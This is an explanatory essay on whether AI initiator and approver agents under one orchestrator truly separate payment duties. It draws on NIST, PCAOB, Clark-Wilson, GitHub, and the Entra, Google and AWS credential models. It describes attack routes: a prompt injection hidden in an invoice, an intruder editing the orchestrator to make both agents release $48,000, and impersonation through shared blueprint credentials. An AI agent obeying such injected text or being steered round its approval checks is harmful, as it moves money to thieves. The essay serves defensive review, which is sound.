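# Separate AI agent identities under one orchestrator: how to tell whether their roles are really separated, and how to separate them

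## Separation of duties and how agent platforms divide a task

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out a sensitive transaction alone. Companies and public bodies apply it to payments, payroll, purchasing and access to computer systems. For payments, one employee usually prepares the payment and a second, using a different account, approves it before any money moves. Software vendors now offer AI agents for both jobs. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that reads documents and operates other software. A company can give each agent its own account, as it does for employees, but a single program may still start both agents, write their instructions and choose what they read. How much protection the second approval gives therefore depends on what controls the agents using those accounts.

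Separation of duties guards against both dishonesty and mistakes. According to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state compliance document, it forces a dishonest user to collude with at least one other user and makes errors rarer. For example, a clerk who can both enter a supplier's bank details and release payments can send the company's money to a private account, or mistype a digit that nobody else checks. If the company splits the work, a thief has to recruit or fool a colleague, and a typing mistake has to get past a second person. The New Zealand Serious Fraud Office's *Segregation of duties* lists splits of this kind, such as not letting employees who maintain vendor records process invoices, and not letting any single employee make, approve and reconcile credit card payments.

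Finance software enforces such splits by checking user accounts. The software described in Microsoft's *Set up and apply segregation of duties* logs a conflict when one user's roles break the company's rules about which duties must stay separate. For employees, checking accounts is a reasonable substitute for checking people, because a login normally belongs to one person, who has their own memory and phone and could lose their job.

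### One invoice, two agents

Suppose a company receives an emailed invoice for $48,000, with new bank details, from a supplier it has paid many times. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have copied its letterhead, and the company can't tell which from the invoice alone. The company has an initiator agent, which drafts the payment, and an approver agent, which releases it. Each agent runs under its own account, but a single orchestrator calls both. The orchestrator is the program that decides which agent runs, when, and with what instructions and context.

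The company is invented, but vendors sell products that fill these roles. Bramwell (2025), in *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, reported that Ramp, an expense management provider, announced agents for invoice coding, invoice approval and payment processing, all working inside one payment platform. Microsoft's Payables Agent acts as an initiator. It reads incoming invoices, matches vendors and accounts, and submits the posting for approval, according to MyBusinessFuture's *When the Agent Posts the Incoming Invoice Themselves* (2026). For approvals, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents and automated workflows, has a preview feature in which a model returns an approve or reject decision.

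It is not entirely clear which financial decisions Microsoft intends that feature to make. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* lists invoice processing as a typical use, in which the model matches amounts to purchase orders and confirms the paperwork. The same FAQ warns that the system "wasn't designed to handle decisions that affect health, safety, finances, or legal status", and gives loan approvals and insurance claims as examples. Approving a routine invoice that matches its purchase order is probably a permitted use. An invoice for $48,000 with new bank details is harder to classify. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* recommends that financial transactions reach a human stage. In its worked example, an AI stage can approve an expense of up to $5,000 without a manager, while larger expenses go to a manager and then to finance staff. However, the company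 that builds the workflow sets the threshold and decides whether to include human stages.

### How the invoice travels

The email arrives and the orchestrator picks it up. *Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Liu, Rotta and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator as the central component that routes each request to the right agent, keeps the context and returns the result. An orchestrator can be ordinary code that follows a fixed sequence, or a language model that plans the work. In this case, the orchestrator recognises an invoice and starts the initiator agent.

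The orchestrator starts an agent by sending text to a model. Most of that text comes from a prompt template, a standard set of instructions that gives the agent's role and the company's payment rules and leaves a space where the orchestrator pastes the invoice. A developer who has written a good template for the initiator may well reuse it for the approver and change little more than the line that names the role.

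The model's answer is also text, and the software around the model turns that answer into actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM agent" to mean this combination of a model with tools, communication protocols and memory. The initiator extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the new account number, and creates a draft payment in the target system (the system that carries out the transaction), which here is the company's payment system.

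An agent acts under its agent identity, the account it uses to authenticate, which holds its permissions and appears in logs. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for these accounts, every agent identity has a unique ID and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. The credentials are stored in a parent object called the blueprint. The initiator's account is allowed to create drafts but not to release them.

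The initiator then leaves a note in shared memory, a store that both agents can read. The note might record that the invoice matches a particular purchase order and that the supplier has changed banks. Some designs keep this store in a database of past conversations. In others, the orchestrator and the agents are modules of one application and share memory directly, a design Liu and colleagues call a modular monolith.

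The orchestrator then starts the approver. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* leaves the designer to choose whether the approver receives the full record so far, a summary, or only a fresh set of instructions. The approver might get the original invoice, the initiator's description of it, or both. It compares what it has with the payment rules, finds that the amount and purchase order agree, and releases the draft under its own account. The payment system checks that one account created the draft, that a different account released it, and that the releasing account has permission to do so. All three checks pass, so the system sends $48,000 to the new bank account.

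### What the separate accounts achieve

The two accounts are most useful for separating permissions. Suppose the emailed invoice contains a hidden instruction to release the payment at once. This is a prompt injection, text in a document or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. If the initiator follows it and tries to release its own draft, the payment system blocks the attempt because the initiator's account lacks that permission. If the company had run both jobs under one account, the attempt would have succeeded. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises using different roles or tools for reading and writing, and requiring an extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion or export.

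Separate accounts also produce separate log entries. According to Microsoft's documentation, Entra audit logs can show which agent identity initiated or performed an operation, that it is an agent rather than an ordinary application or user, and which blueprint it came from. An investigator who pulls the records for the $48,000 payment can see which account drafted it, which account released it, and when each acted. These fields don't show what instruction led an account to act, so the investigator has to look for that elsewhere, most likely in the orchestrator's records, if it keeps any.

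An administrator can also disable one agent identity without affecting the others, an action that Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* calls "object-scoped". If the approver has been releasing bad payments, the administrator can disable it alone. The approver then stops receiving access tokens, the short-lived passes that let an account use other systems. The initiator continues to draft payments, but nobody releases them. Microsoft says the administration page for each agent identity shows its permissions, roles, owners, sponsors, logs and status, so a company can review the approver without searching through the initiator's activity.

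These benefits matter, and a company that runs both agents under one account should give each its own before addressing subtler problems. But the benefits only apply when one agent goes wrong by itself.

### Control dependence and error dependence

Two agents can fail together in two ways.

Control dependence means that one party or component can make both agents act. Suppose an intruder can edit the orchestrator's configuration. The intruder has the orchestrator tell the initiator to draft a payment of $48,000 to an account the intruder chooses. The orchestrator then calls the approver with added instructions saying that the finance department has confirmed the new bank details by telephone, so the approver should release the payment. Each agent does its own job under its own account, but the intruder doesn't have to persuade a second person to take part, as a human thief in the same position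 would.

An orchestrator can mislead its agents even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe the central orchestrator as a "single point of control" and note that its failures affect every agent below it, partly because those agents generally cannot see the whole task. They are mostly concerned with unreliable models, such as an orchestrator that divides up the work badly, and say little about deliberate attack. But an attacker who took control of the orchestrator could use the same structure to mislead the agents on purpose.

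Error dependence means that one cause can make both agents wrong about the same case. Here nobody has tampered with the orchestrator, and it works as intended, but the invoice is forged and comes with a convincing letter announcing the change of bank. Both agents read the same file and have no other source for the supplier's bank details, so both accept the new account number. The result is a joint miss, in which the initiator submits a bad request and the approver approves it.

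There are good reasons to expect this of current systems, though the evidence here only explains how errors could spread and doesn't measure how often a payment approver would catch them. Microsoft acknowledges in its own FAQ that its AI approvals work only with the data they are given, and that they can neither ask a clarifying question nor sense that an expense looks too high for the trip. Reid and colleagues add that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, and that an agent typically treats flawed input from another agent as sound and builds on it. In their invented example, a factory's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000.

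Control dependence is mostly either present or absent, but error dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the initiator submits 10 out of every 100 forged invoices, and the approver, shown all 100, would also approve 10. If their mistakes are independent, about 1 forgery in 100 gets past both. If both agents miss the same 10, all 10 get through and the approver has added nothing. Real pairs presumably fall between these cases. From here on, "nominal separation" means that two identities have control dependence, or error dependence strong enough that the second check adds little.

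A pair of agents can have one kind of dependence without the other, so a repair that removes one may leave the other in place. If the company moves the approver to a different orchestrator, run by the treasury department with its own administrators, an intruder in the first orchestrator can no longer command both agents. But if the approver still reads only the emailed invoice, the forgery still works. If the company instead keeps the single orchestrator and has the approver compare the bank details with a supplier record that staff confirmed by telephone, that stops the forgery, but someone who controls the orchestrator can still make it skip the comparison or give the approver a false result.

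Hidden instructions can create both error dependence and control dependence. Microsoft warns in its FAQ that documents may contain text that overrides the prompt. If both agents read the invoice, one hidden sentence can mislead both, which is error dependence. If it does so reliably, its author can make both agents act, which is control dependence through the document.

### Why distinct accounts rule out neither

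An account check establishes which account made a request and what that account may do, but not why the request was made. When the approver's account presents a valid token and asks for the release, the payment system can confirm that the token belongs to the approver and that the approver did not create the draft. It cannot determine from the token whether the same compromised program instructed both the initiator and the approver, or whether both agents took the bank details from the same forged page.

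Separation of duties between people has the same weakness. Two clerks may answer to one manager who can pressure both, and many human approvers sign whatever arrives when they are busy. This is a reason not to hold agents to a standard that people never met. But a manager who wants a fraudulent payment must persuade two people, either of whom can refuse, call the supplier or report the request, while whoever controls the orchestrator only has to edit some text. The approving agent has only the checks that its instructions and tools provide, and the same orchestrator may supply those as well.

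Common designs can reduce the separation between the two agents further. Microsoft's guide to orchestration patterns describes a maker-checker loop in which one agent proposes, another criticises, and a chat manager controls the turns, with all the agents' messages going into one shared thread. Microsoft considers the shared thread an advantage because it makes the exchange easy to audit, and it surely is one when the agents are drafting a document. When they are handling a payment, however, the checker reads the maker's case before making its own assessment, and the same manager schedules both agents. Microsoft does say that agents in this kind of group chat typically do not change running systems. It also advises designers to isolate agents from one another as far as is practical and to avoid shared single points of failure, but its examples concern computing capacity and rate limits. A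 team could therefore follow this advice and still leave one orchestrator in charge of both sides of a payment.

The records of the $48,000 payment would look the same whether the supplier really did change banks and both agents checked properly, an intruder steered both agents through the orchestrator, or a forged letter deceived both. In each case, the payment system holds a draft from one account and a release from another, and every permission is in order.

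## Whether the rules ask for two accounts or two independent parties

A company could show an auditor the records of the $48,000 payment and argue that it had separated the duties, because one account drafted the payment and another released it. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the relevant rule requires two accounts or two independent parties. The people who wrote the main rules had employees in mind and used "user", "individual" and "person" interchangeably, which did little harm while each account belonged to one employee.

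### NIST's wording

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies have to apply it, and many companies follow it by choice. Two of its entries are relevant to the payment: AC-5, on separation of duties, and AC-3(2), on dual authorization.

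AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation", and then to set up access permissions that support the separation. According to the control's guidance (reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*), the purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". The guidance describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles".

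A role is a set of duties, and one person can hold two roles. A clerk who held both the drafting and releasing roles could steal money without colluding with anyone, which AC-5 is meant to prevent, so the roles need different holders. The words "or roles" are still the best support in the text for a company with two agents, since an initiator and an approver plainly have different roles. But those words don't settle whether two agents under one orchestrator count as different holders.

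The rest of the guidance, as Open Security Architecture reprints it, makes that harder to accept. It tells organisations to consider their systems as a whole, because violations can span several systems and applications. A review of only the payment system's accounts would miss an orchestrator that runs elsewhere. The guidance also lists IA-12, identity proofing, among the controls that enforce the separation. In identity proofing, an organisation checks evidence that a person applying for an account is who they claim to be, which lets it treat two accounts as two people. Nothing comparable happens when an administrator creates two agent identities for the same program.

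AC-3(2) is stricter because it requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before the system executes it. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* gives "two-person control" as another name for this. Organisations are also supposed to consider rotating the duty among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation wouldn't reduce that risk with our two agents, because the same orchestrator would instruct whichever agent was approving.

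NIST's glossary definition of *dual authorization* goes further still, calling for at least two authorised persons, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. NIST adapted this definition from rules about storing and handling restricted resources, so it doesn't transfer perfectly to payments. But it requires that the second person be able to notice a fault, which no account check can establish. An approver agent that receives only the initiator's summary of the invoice probably couldn't notice one.

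NIST includes AC-5 in its standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. AC-3(2) is in none of these sets, so an organisation chooses whether to adopt it and which actions it covers. Neither text mentions AI agents. In August 2025, NIST added three controls to the catalogue, all in the system acquisition and system integrity families rather than access control.

### The standard for financial audits

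The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted *AS 2201* in 2007 as its standard for auditing a US public company's internal control over financial reporting. The auditor judges whether the company's controls, when operated by people with the necessary authority and competence, can prevent or detect errors and fraud that would materially misstate its financial statements. The standard doesn't require two accounts or two people to handle every payment. It gives segregation of duties as an example in a note on smaller companies, which may have too few accounting staff to divide the work. In that case, the auditor considers whether other controls achieve the same objective.

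This standard is a test of results, and two account names are weak evidence of passing it. An auditor applying it to the $48,000 payment would want to know whether the approver would have caught a forged change of bank details.

The standard also acknowledges that people can get around internal controls by colluding, and that managers can override them. Whoever controls an orchestrator is more like a manager who overrides controls than like two clerks who collude.

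A company might instead present the two agents together as one automated control. AS 2201 generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that an individual performs, if the company's general IT controls are effective, including those over who can change the software. This seems to me more candid than calling the agents two reviewers, and it directs the auditor's attention to the people who can edit the orchestrator. However, auditors trust automated controls largely because conventional software treats the same input the same way every time. A language model may approve an invoice one day and reject an identical one the next, so the company would need evidence of how reliable the approving agent is.

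### Clark and Wilson, and policies that count users

Computer scientists have specified separation of duties more precisely than the regulators have. The best-known version is in David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care mostly about the integrity of their records, whereas military security had concentrated on secrecy.

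In their model, users can't edit important data directly and can only run approved procedures on it. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Someone has to certify that this list satisfies separation of duties. The system then authenticates each user and enforces the list. Anyone who can certify a procedure, or change who may run it, must not be able to run it.

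Clark and Wilson use a purchase to explain why the division works. One person authorises the order, a second records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. A computer can check that these records agree, but not whether a crate reached the loading dock. The company relies on the person at the dock for that, so a dishonest buyer would need that person's help to get a fictitious order paid. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that the method fails if the employees conspire.

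In this model, each user is a person who makes their own decisions and sees something of the world that the others don't. Our two agents, which share an orchestrator and an emailed invoice, may do neither. Under the model, whoever certifies the list for the company could refuse to treat them as separate users. That takes human judgement, because the enforcement software will accept any two names on the list.

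Ninghui Li, Mahesh Tripunitara and Ziad Bizri gave a general definition of separation of duty in their 2007 paper *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty*. A sensitive task requires a set of permissions P = {p₁, …, pₙ}, and the company chooses a number k, where 1 < k ≤ n. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all the permissions in P between them, so at least k users must cooperate to complete the task.

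For the invoice, P = {create a draft, release a draft} and k = 2. The initiator's account can only create drafts, and the approver's account can only release them. Neither account has both permissions, so the policy holds.

The same formula can be applied with each "user" defined as any person or component that can make accounts act, holding the permissions of every account it can direct. The orchestrator directs both agents, so it has {create a draft, release a draft}, which is the whole of P. It can complete the task alone, so the policy fails. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri didn't make this substitution, but their definition needs no other change to express control dependence. The definition can't express error dependence, because a set of permissions contains no information about what its holder knows or is likely to get wrong.

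They also proved that checking such a policy directly is computationally hard in the general case, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly. Companies usually enforce it indirectly, by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive so that nobody can hold, say, both the drafting role and the releasing role. This can fail even with human users. If a third role, such as payments supervisor, includes both permissions, one person can have both without breaking the exclusion. With only two agents and two permissions, the policy is easy to check, but it is hard to find out who can direct each account because a permission table doesn't record it.

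### Microsoft's recommendation and its critics

The Cloud Adoption Framework, Microsoft's guidance for organisations that use its cloud, has covered the adoption of AI agents since December 2025, according to its published list of changes. It advises companies to start with several agents only where specific conditions call for it, such as a regulation that requires strict data isolation. In its financial services example, one agent prepares transactions and another validates them, so that the architecture enforces separation of duties.

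This makes sense for security, because a breach of one agent should stay within that agent's boundary. The recommendation also refers to independent processing environments for data of different security classifications, which require much more than two accounts. So Microsoft arguably has real isolation in mind, but a reader could easily take the finance example to mean that any two agents are enough.

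Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* tells companies to give every agent a distinct identity, so that they can attribute each action to one agent and enforce policy on it. The purpose is accountability, and Microsoft doesn't claim there that agents with distinct identities decide independently. In its separate security advice, Microsoft warns that roles that each look reasonable can combine into a high-impact chain of actions, and tells companies to analyse permissions in aggregate. It also says each downstream service should recheck roles and scope on every call, without implicitly trusting the orchestrator. A payment system that followed this advice would still accept a release that the orchestrator had told the approver to make.

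Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that segregation of duties works because a human can't approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". In its example, one agent is allowed to draft a payment instruction, a second to validate the formatting, and a third to submit validated instructions. Each permission passes an access review, but together they give the agents an authority to pay that nobody granted. This chain would pass a policy that only counts accounts, with k = 3.

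Kovrr's reasoning seems right to me, but the company sells software for governing AI agents and gives no data on how often this happens. The reasoning also gives people somewhat too much credit, since a clerk who knows a colleague's password can approve their own request too. NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the accounts that software uses, similarly points out that logs may show two events even though one authority made the decision.

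Kovrr recommends putting proposing and approving identities in different trust tiers, with no delegation path between them. I think the rule should also forbid a common source that can direct both tiers. In the $48,000 payment, the orchestrator calls the initiator and the approver in turn, and the initiator delegates nothing to the approver. A reviewer who searched only for a delegation path from initiator to approver would find none and pass the design.

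Some practitioners rely on the weaker reading. An architect at Globalmicro, an IT company, describes building one agent to assess compliance with ISO 27001, a security management standard, and another to assess the configuration of Microsoft 365. The architect cites the standard's requirement for segregation of duties as a reason for having two. Dividing the subjects may well make each agent better at its job, but it would not in itself stop the architect, who built both, from making them agree.

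*Control 2.8*, part of an unofficial governance framework for financial firms, instead separates the people behind the agents. It requires four different people to create, review, approve and deploy each agent in enterprise-wide use. This is closer to the intent of AC-5, although it governs how an agent is put into service, not what happens to each payment afterwards. The same page warns that checks based on security group membership may not apply to service principals, the accounts that applications use, because those accounts authenticate without belonging to a user group. A company that copied its employee rules to software accounts might find that the rules had no effect.

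### GitHub treats a person and their agent as one party

GitHub, which hosts software code, has faced the same problem and had to decide which approvals count. A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, and the project's owners can require one or more approvals before anyone merges it. Developers could get around this requirement by having a script in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, supply the approval. GitHub (2022) added a setting that lets organisations stop such approvals from counting, but left them counting by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

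GitHub applies a stricter rule to Copilot cloud agent, an AI system that writes code on request. When a developer asks the agent for a change, the pull request comes from Copilot, so a simple comparison of accounts would let the developer approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the developer's approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve the pull request before it is merged. An earlier version of that page says the restriction applies to the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. GitHub says the restriction is meant to maintain the controls that people expect from the "Required approvals" rule.

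In effect, GitHub treats a person and the agent they instruct as one party. To do this, it needs only a record of who gave the instruction. A payment system could use the same rule, so that an employee who tells the initiator agent to pay a supplier may not also release the payment. By the same logic, an orchestrator that instructs both the initiator and the approver has made and approved the same request.

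On September 1, GitHub announced that administrators can now count approvals from a second AI product, Copilot code review (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new changes to the code cancel an earlier approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot code review would give a full review to pull requests opened by Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's code review documentation doesn't make clear whether the reviewer's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer on a project that requires one approval could request a change from one Copilot product, get another to approve it, and merge it without a second person reviewing it.

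According to GitHub, one repository configuration determines which outside tools and data sources both the writing agent and the reviewer can reach, although administrators can switch that access off for the reviewer. The reviewer also reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a way for a team to try out new instructions before adopting them, but it also means that whoever wrote the change may have rewritten the reviewer's instructions. By default, the writing agent gets what GitHub calls a "second opinion" from Copilot code review and tries to fix any problems before it finishes, so a later approval from the same reviewer may add little.

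A user of Cursor, another AI coding tool, ran into the older rule. In the forum post *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, the user explains that an automation for approving low-risk changes can't approve changes that other Cursor automations created. The user asks for a different identity for the review, and considers setting one up by hand. I have some sympathy, because the changes are things like minor documentation edits. But a second identity would only satisfy the account check. If a team thinks that a documentation edit doesn't need a second reviewer, it would do better to drop the requirement for those files than to have one system act as both author and reviewer.

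### What a defensible reading requires

The plain reading of AC-3(2) is that two people must approve. The control refers to individuals, it is also called two-person control, and NIST's definition refers to persons. A company that has adopted it for payments should not count an agent as either approver, whatever account the agent uses, unless whoever enforces the control has agreed otherwise.

AC-5 and AS 2201 are more flexible. I think a company could defend a two-agent arrangement under either if it can show that no single person or component can make both agents act on the same payment, and that the approver has a real chance of catching a bad request. To have that chance, the approver needs information the initiator didn't supply and must be able to refuse. The first condition follows from AC-5, which addresses wrongdoing that needs no collusion. The second follows from AS 2201's test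 of whether a control would prevent or detect a misstatement.

This is stricter than anything companies manage with people. A database administrator, for instance, may be able to alter any record in the payment system. The rules take this kind of power into account. AC-5's guidance keeps staff who administer access from also administering audit functions, and AS 2201 recognises override by managers as a limit on any control. A company can likewise tolerate a powerful administrator of its agents if somebody outside that administrator's control can see and challenge the administrator's actions. An orchestrator is a harder case than a database administrator because it takes part in every payment, not only in exceptional circumstances.

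If a company can't meet both conditions, it should describe the two agents as one party with an automated check, and have a person or a separately controlled system give the second approval. It can still keep the approver agent, which may catch many mistakes.

Neither AC-5 nor AS 2201 settles whether software can ever be the second party to a transaction, or how different two agents' errors must be for the second check to count. They also don't settle whether two agents are separate when different employees are accountable for them but the same team maintains the orchestrator. Until NIST, the PCAOB or another authority answers these questions, a company that relies on two agents is relying on its own interpretation. The company would be wise to write that interpretation down and show it to its auditor before the first disputed payment.

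## Checking who can act as each agent

Suppose a company claims that no single person or component can make both of its payment agents act. A reviewer can test the claim by listing, for each agent, every person and program able to do at least one of these things:

- obtain a token for the agent's account
- change the account's permissions
- edit the agent's code or prompt
- deploy the agent, which means installing and starting a version of it

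The reviewer then looks for names that appear on both lists.

Any one of these powers is enough to bypass the agent's checks. Someone who can obtain the approver's token can send the release for the $48,000 straight to the payment system without any model reading the invoice. Someone who can change permissions can let another account they control release payments. A developer with access to the approver's code can replace its comparison of invoice and purchase order with a line that always approves. Whoever deploys the agent can install a different program under the same account.

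An employee who can edit the initiator's prompt and obtain the approver's token belongs on both lists, even though the two powers differ. The reviewer should therefore note beside each name how that person can act as the agent. The lists should also include anyone who can gain one of these powers without asking permission, for instance by resetting a developer's password or joining a group that holds an administrative role. Programs belong on the lists on the same terms as people, including the orchestrator if it can use an agent's credential. The reviewer should check separately what the orchestrator's instructions can get an agent to do.

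### One credential behind two Entra accounts

A reviewer has to check the credentials each account depends on, as well as the account itself. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for example, an agent identity has no password or key of its own and depends on the credentials in its blueprint, which many agents can share.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how an agent gets its token. Say the approver is about to release the $48,000 through a payment system that accepts Entra tokens. The service that runs the agents authenticates to Entra with the blueprint's credential and names the approver as the agent to act as. Entra returns an intermediate token that can only be used to get another token. The service presents it in place of a password, and Entra issues a second token that identifies its holder as the approver. To act as the initiator, the service repeats both exchanges with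 the same credential but names the initiator instead.

Microsoft calls this impersonation. The agent appears as the client in the token and in the audit logs, "even though the blueprint performed the actual token exchange". The sign-in logs distinguish blueprints from agents, but Microsoft says in its FAQ that audit logs list an agent's operations as those of an ordinary service principal. An investigator therefore has to look up the object ID to learn that an agent was involved. Even knowing that both tokens came through one blueprint wouldn't reveal a theft, because the legitimate service obtains them the same way.

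Microsoft's page describing blueprints states in its credentials section that credentials are kept on the blueprint. An earlier sentence on the page could mislead a reviewer because it describes each agent as having "its own identity, credentials, and permissions". In 2026, the security firm Compass Security tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity and could not.

Microsoft says that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials affects every agent identity under it. Microsoft therefore advises using one blueprint per trust boundary. A trust boundary encloses components that an intruder could compromise together. Microsoft treats agents as sharing a boundary if they share a runtime, secrets, file system and network.

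Microsoft recommends one blueprint, with a separate identity for each agent, when several agents work in sequence, run in one environment and have different responsibilities and permissions. Its example is a retailer with one agent for store inventory, one for comparing products and one for supplier inventory. Sharing a credential adds little risk there, because a thief who can read one inventory gains only a bit more by reading another. This is good general advice, but the invoice agents fit the same description almost exactly, so a team could easily follow it and put both under one blueprint. A thief who stole their shared credential would then have both halves of a payment.

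The planning guide does call for separate blueprints where "a credential compromise must not spread to peer agents", and a payment and its approval meet that condition. However, it lists role separation as a reason for more agent identities, not for more blueprints, and it specifically rejects separate audit trails as a reason for a second blueprint. Microsoft also says that the company, not Entra, decides where its trust boundaries lie, so a company that wants separation of duties has to decide to put a boundary between the initiator and the approver.

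A second blueprint doesn't separate two agents if one server stores the credentials of both blueprints, because an intruder on that server can act as both agents. Microsoft recommends managed identities for agents that run on Azure, its cloud service, because Azure then handles the credential and developers have no secret to copy. This is safer, but a program running on a machine that has the managed identity can still request tokens, so the reviewer has to check who can run code on that machine.

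When an orchestrator's agents cross trust boundaries, Microsoft's pattern gives one blueprint to the orchestrator and one to each group of agents that a separate team or platform operates. Here too, a company might put the initiator and the approver in the same group. The reviewer should look up each agent's parent blueprint and find out where its credential is kept.

Many other agents may depend on the same blueprint. Datadog gives a limit of 250 agent identities per tenant, which is the part of Entra that one organisation administers. According to Microsoft's FAQ, that limit applies only to outside management platforms that act without a signed-in user. Microsoft's own Foundry and Copilot Studio are exempt, so one of their blueprints could authenticate more than 250 agents.

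### Who controls a blueprint

Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as its agents, because Entra will accept the new credential just as it accepts the old one. Compass ran roughly 460 tests to find out which roles, ownership relationships and software permissions allow such changes, and only 60 attempts succeeded. A blueprint's owners could carry out every action that Compass tried on it, as could holders of two built-in roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator. Some permissions that companies grant to software were also sufficient.

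An owner in Entra is a technical administrator of one object. According to Microsoft, owners can manage credentials and appoint more owners, and an owner can be a guest from outside the company or a service principal. An agent's sponsors have no such control. Compass found that sponsors could only add more sponsors, though Microsoft also lets them disable an agent and request access on its behalf. Naming a payables manager as the initiator's sponsor and a treasury manager as the approver's therefore divides accountability for the two agents without dividing control of them.

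Ownership can overlap without anyone intending it. Microsoft automatically makes the person who creates a blueprint its owner. If one developer creates separate blueprints for the two agents, that developer owns both and can act as either agent until somebody removes the ownership.

Microsoft's documentation lists Cloud Application Administrator among the roles that can manage agent identities, but Compass found in its tests that the role could not control any of the objects. The product may have changed, or Microsoft and Compass may mean different things by "manage". A reviewer should keep the role on both lists unless a test in the company's own tenant rules it out.

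Administrators are harder to keep off both lists. Companies often use custom roles, or groupings called administrative units, to restrict an administrator to one department. Microsoft says in its FAQ that neither works for agents, and suggests using ownership to limit who can manage particular ones. But making a treasury employee the approver's owner takes no power away from an Agent ID Administrator, whose role covers the whole tenant.

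Outside vendors may also belong on both lists. A vendor can publish a blueprint from its own tenant, and its customers can create agents from that blueprint in theirs. Datadog points out that a credential added in the vendor's tenant works for the agents in every customer's tenant. If a company bought both payment agents under one vendor's blueprint, it would have to list the vendor as able to act as either, and it probably couldn't see who at the vendor can do so. For the same reason, moving one agent to a different tenant doesn't separate the two if its blueprint stays the same.

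An agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint. Compass found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own directory entry, although they take effect when Entra issues a token. An administrator who meant to give a permission only to the approver could grant it on a blueprint that the initiator shares, and the initiator might receive it too. A reviewer who compared only the two agents' directory entries wouldn't see that the initiator had it.

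### Google Cloud and AWS

Google Cloud's design starts out stronger because it gives each agent its own identity and its own 24-hour certificate, which Google renews automatically. Access tokens for Google's services are tied to that certificate. If an orchestrator obtained the approver's token and tried to use it from another environment, Google's service would reject it. Google also says that other accounts can't impersonate an agent identity.

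This separates the payment agents only if the company deploys them separately and leaves the token protection on. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that the identity belongs to the deployed instance, regardless of which framework the developers used. If a team writes the initiator and the approver as two parts of one program and deploys it once, both presumably run under one identity. Google lets customers turn off the token protection for special cases, such as sharing tokens among agents, but strongly discourages this.

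The third condition is that no single person or program can change the code of both agents. Google lets a customer create an identity before adding the agent's code, so an administrator can set the permissions before any code runs. This also means that the certificate shows where the code runs, not what it does. A developer who can update both instances can make each one send a request under its own genuine certificate.

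Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies more on the customer's access rules. An agent deployed on AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, automatically gets its own identity, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*. The agent uses this identity to get a token, which it then uses to retrieve stored credentials for other systems. A program requests the token by giving the agent's name, as the request format in AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* shows. The permissions that the customer has assigned to the orchestrator stop it from giving the approver's name.

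AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes a sample role that lets a running agent request tokens only for identities whose names begin with that agent's name and a hyphen. Companies can also create identities by hand and choose their names. If they name two of them payments-initiator and payments-approver, a rule covering every name that begins with "payments-" would include both. AWS also offers a ready-made full-access policy, under which an orchestrator could probably obtain tokens for both agents. AWS recommends replacing that policy with a narrower one.

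The stored credentials need checking too. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* includes a sample policy that gives three agents access to the same source of credentials. That's reasonable for agents that all use the same weather service, for example. But if the initiator and the approver log in to the payment system with the same stored key, the payment system can't distinguish between them, even if they have separate identities in AWS.

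Of the three platforms, Google comes closest to giving each agent a credential that the orchestrator cannot use. On AWS, whether the orchestrator can use an agent's credential depends on the permission rules, and in Entra it depends on who can use each blueprint's credential. On all three, someone who controls the software behind two agents can still act through both.

### Deployment pipelines and shared administrators

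Most companies install software with a deployment pipeline, an automated program that takes code from a repository, tests it and puts it into service. If one pipeline deploys both payment agents, anyone who controls the pipeline can change both. Prompt templates are often kept in the same repository as the code, and then the pipeline installs them too.

Pipelines tend to have broad permissions. AWS says that the identity running its deployment command may need to create access roles or assign existing ones to the resources it sets up, and advises companies to confine such permissions to development and testing. A pipeline that can choose any role could start a new program with the approver's role without changing the real approver. Microsoft Entra lets a service principal own an agent so that software can manage it without a person. The reviewer then has to find out who controls that software.

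Suppose the company in our example responded to an earlier review by giving each agent its own blueprint and storing the credentials on different servers. The reviewer's notes might now look like this.

| Person or program | Route to the initiator | Route to the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's server | Stores the initiator's blueprint credential | None found |
| Treasury's server | None found | Stores the approver's blueprint credential |
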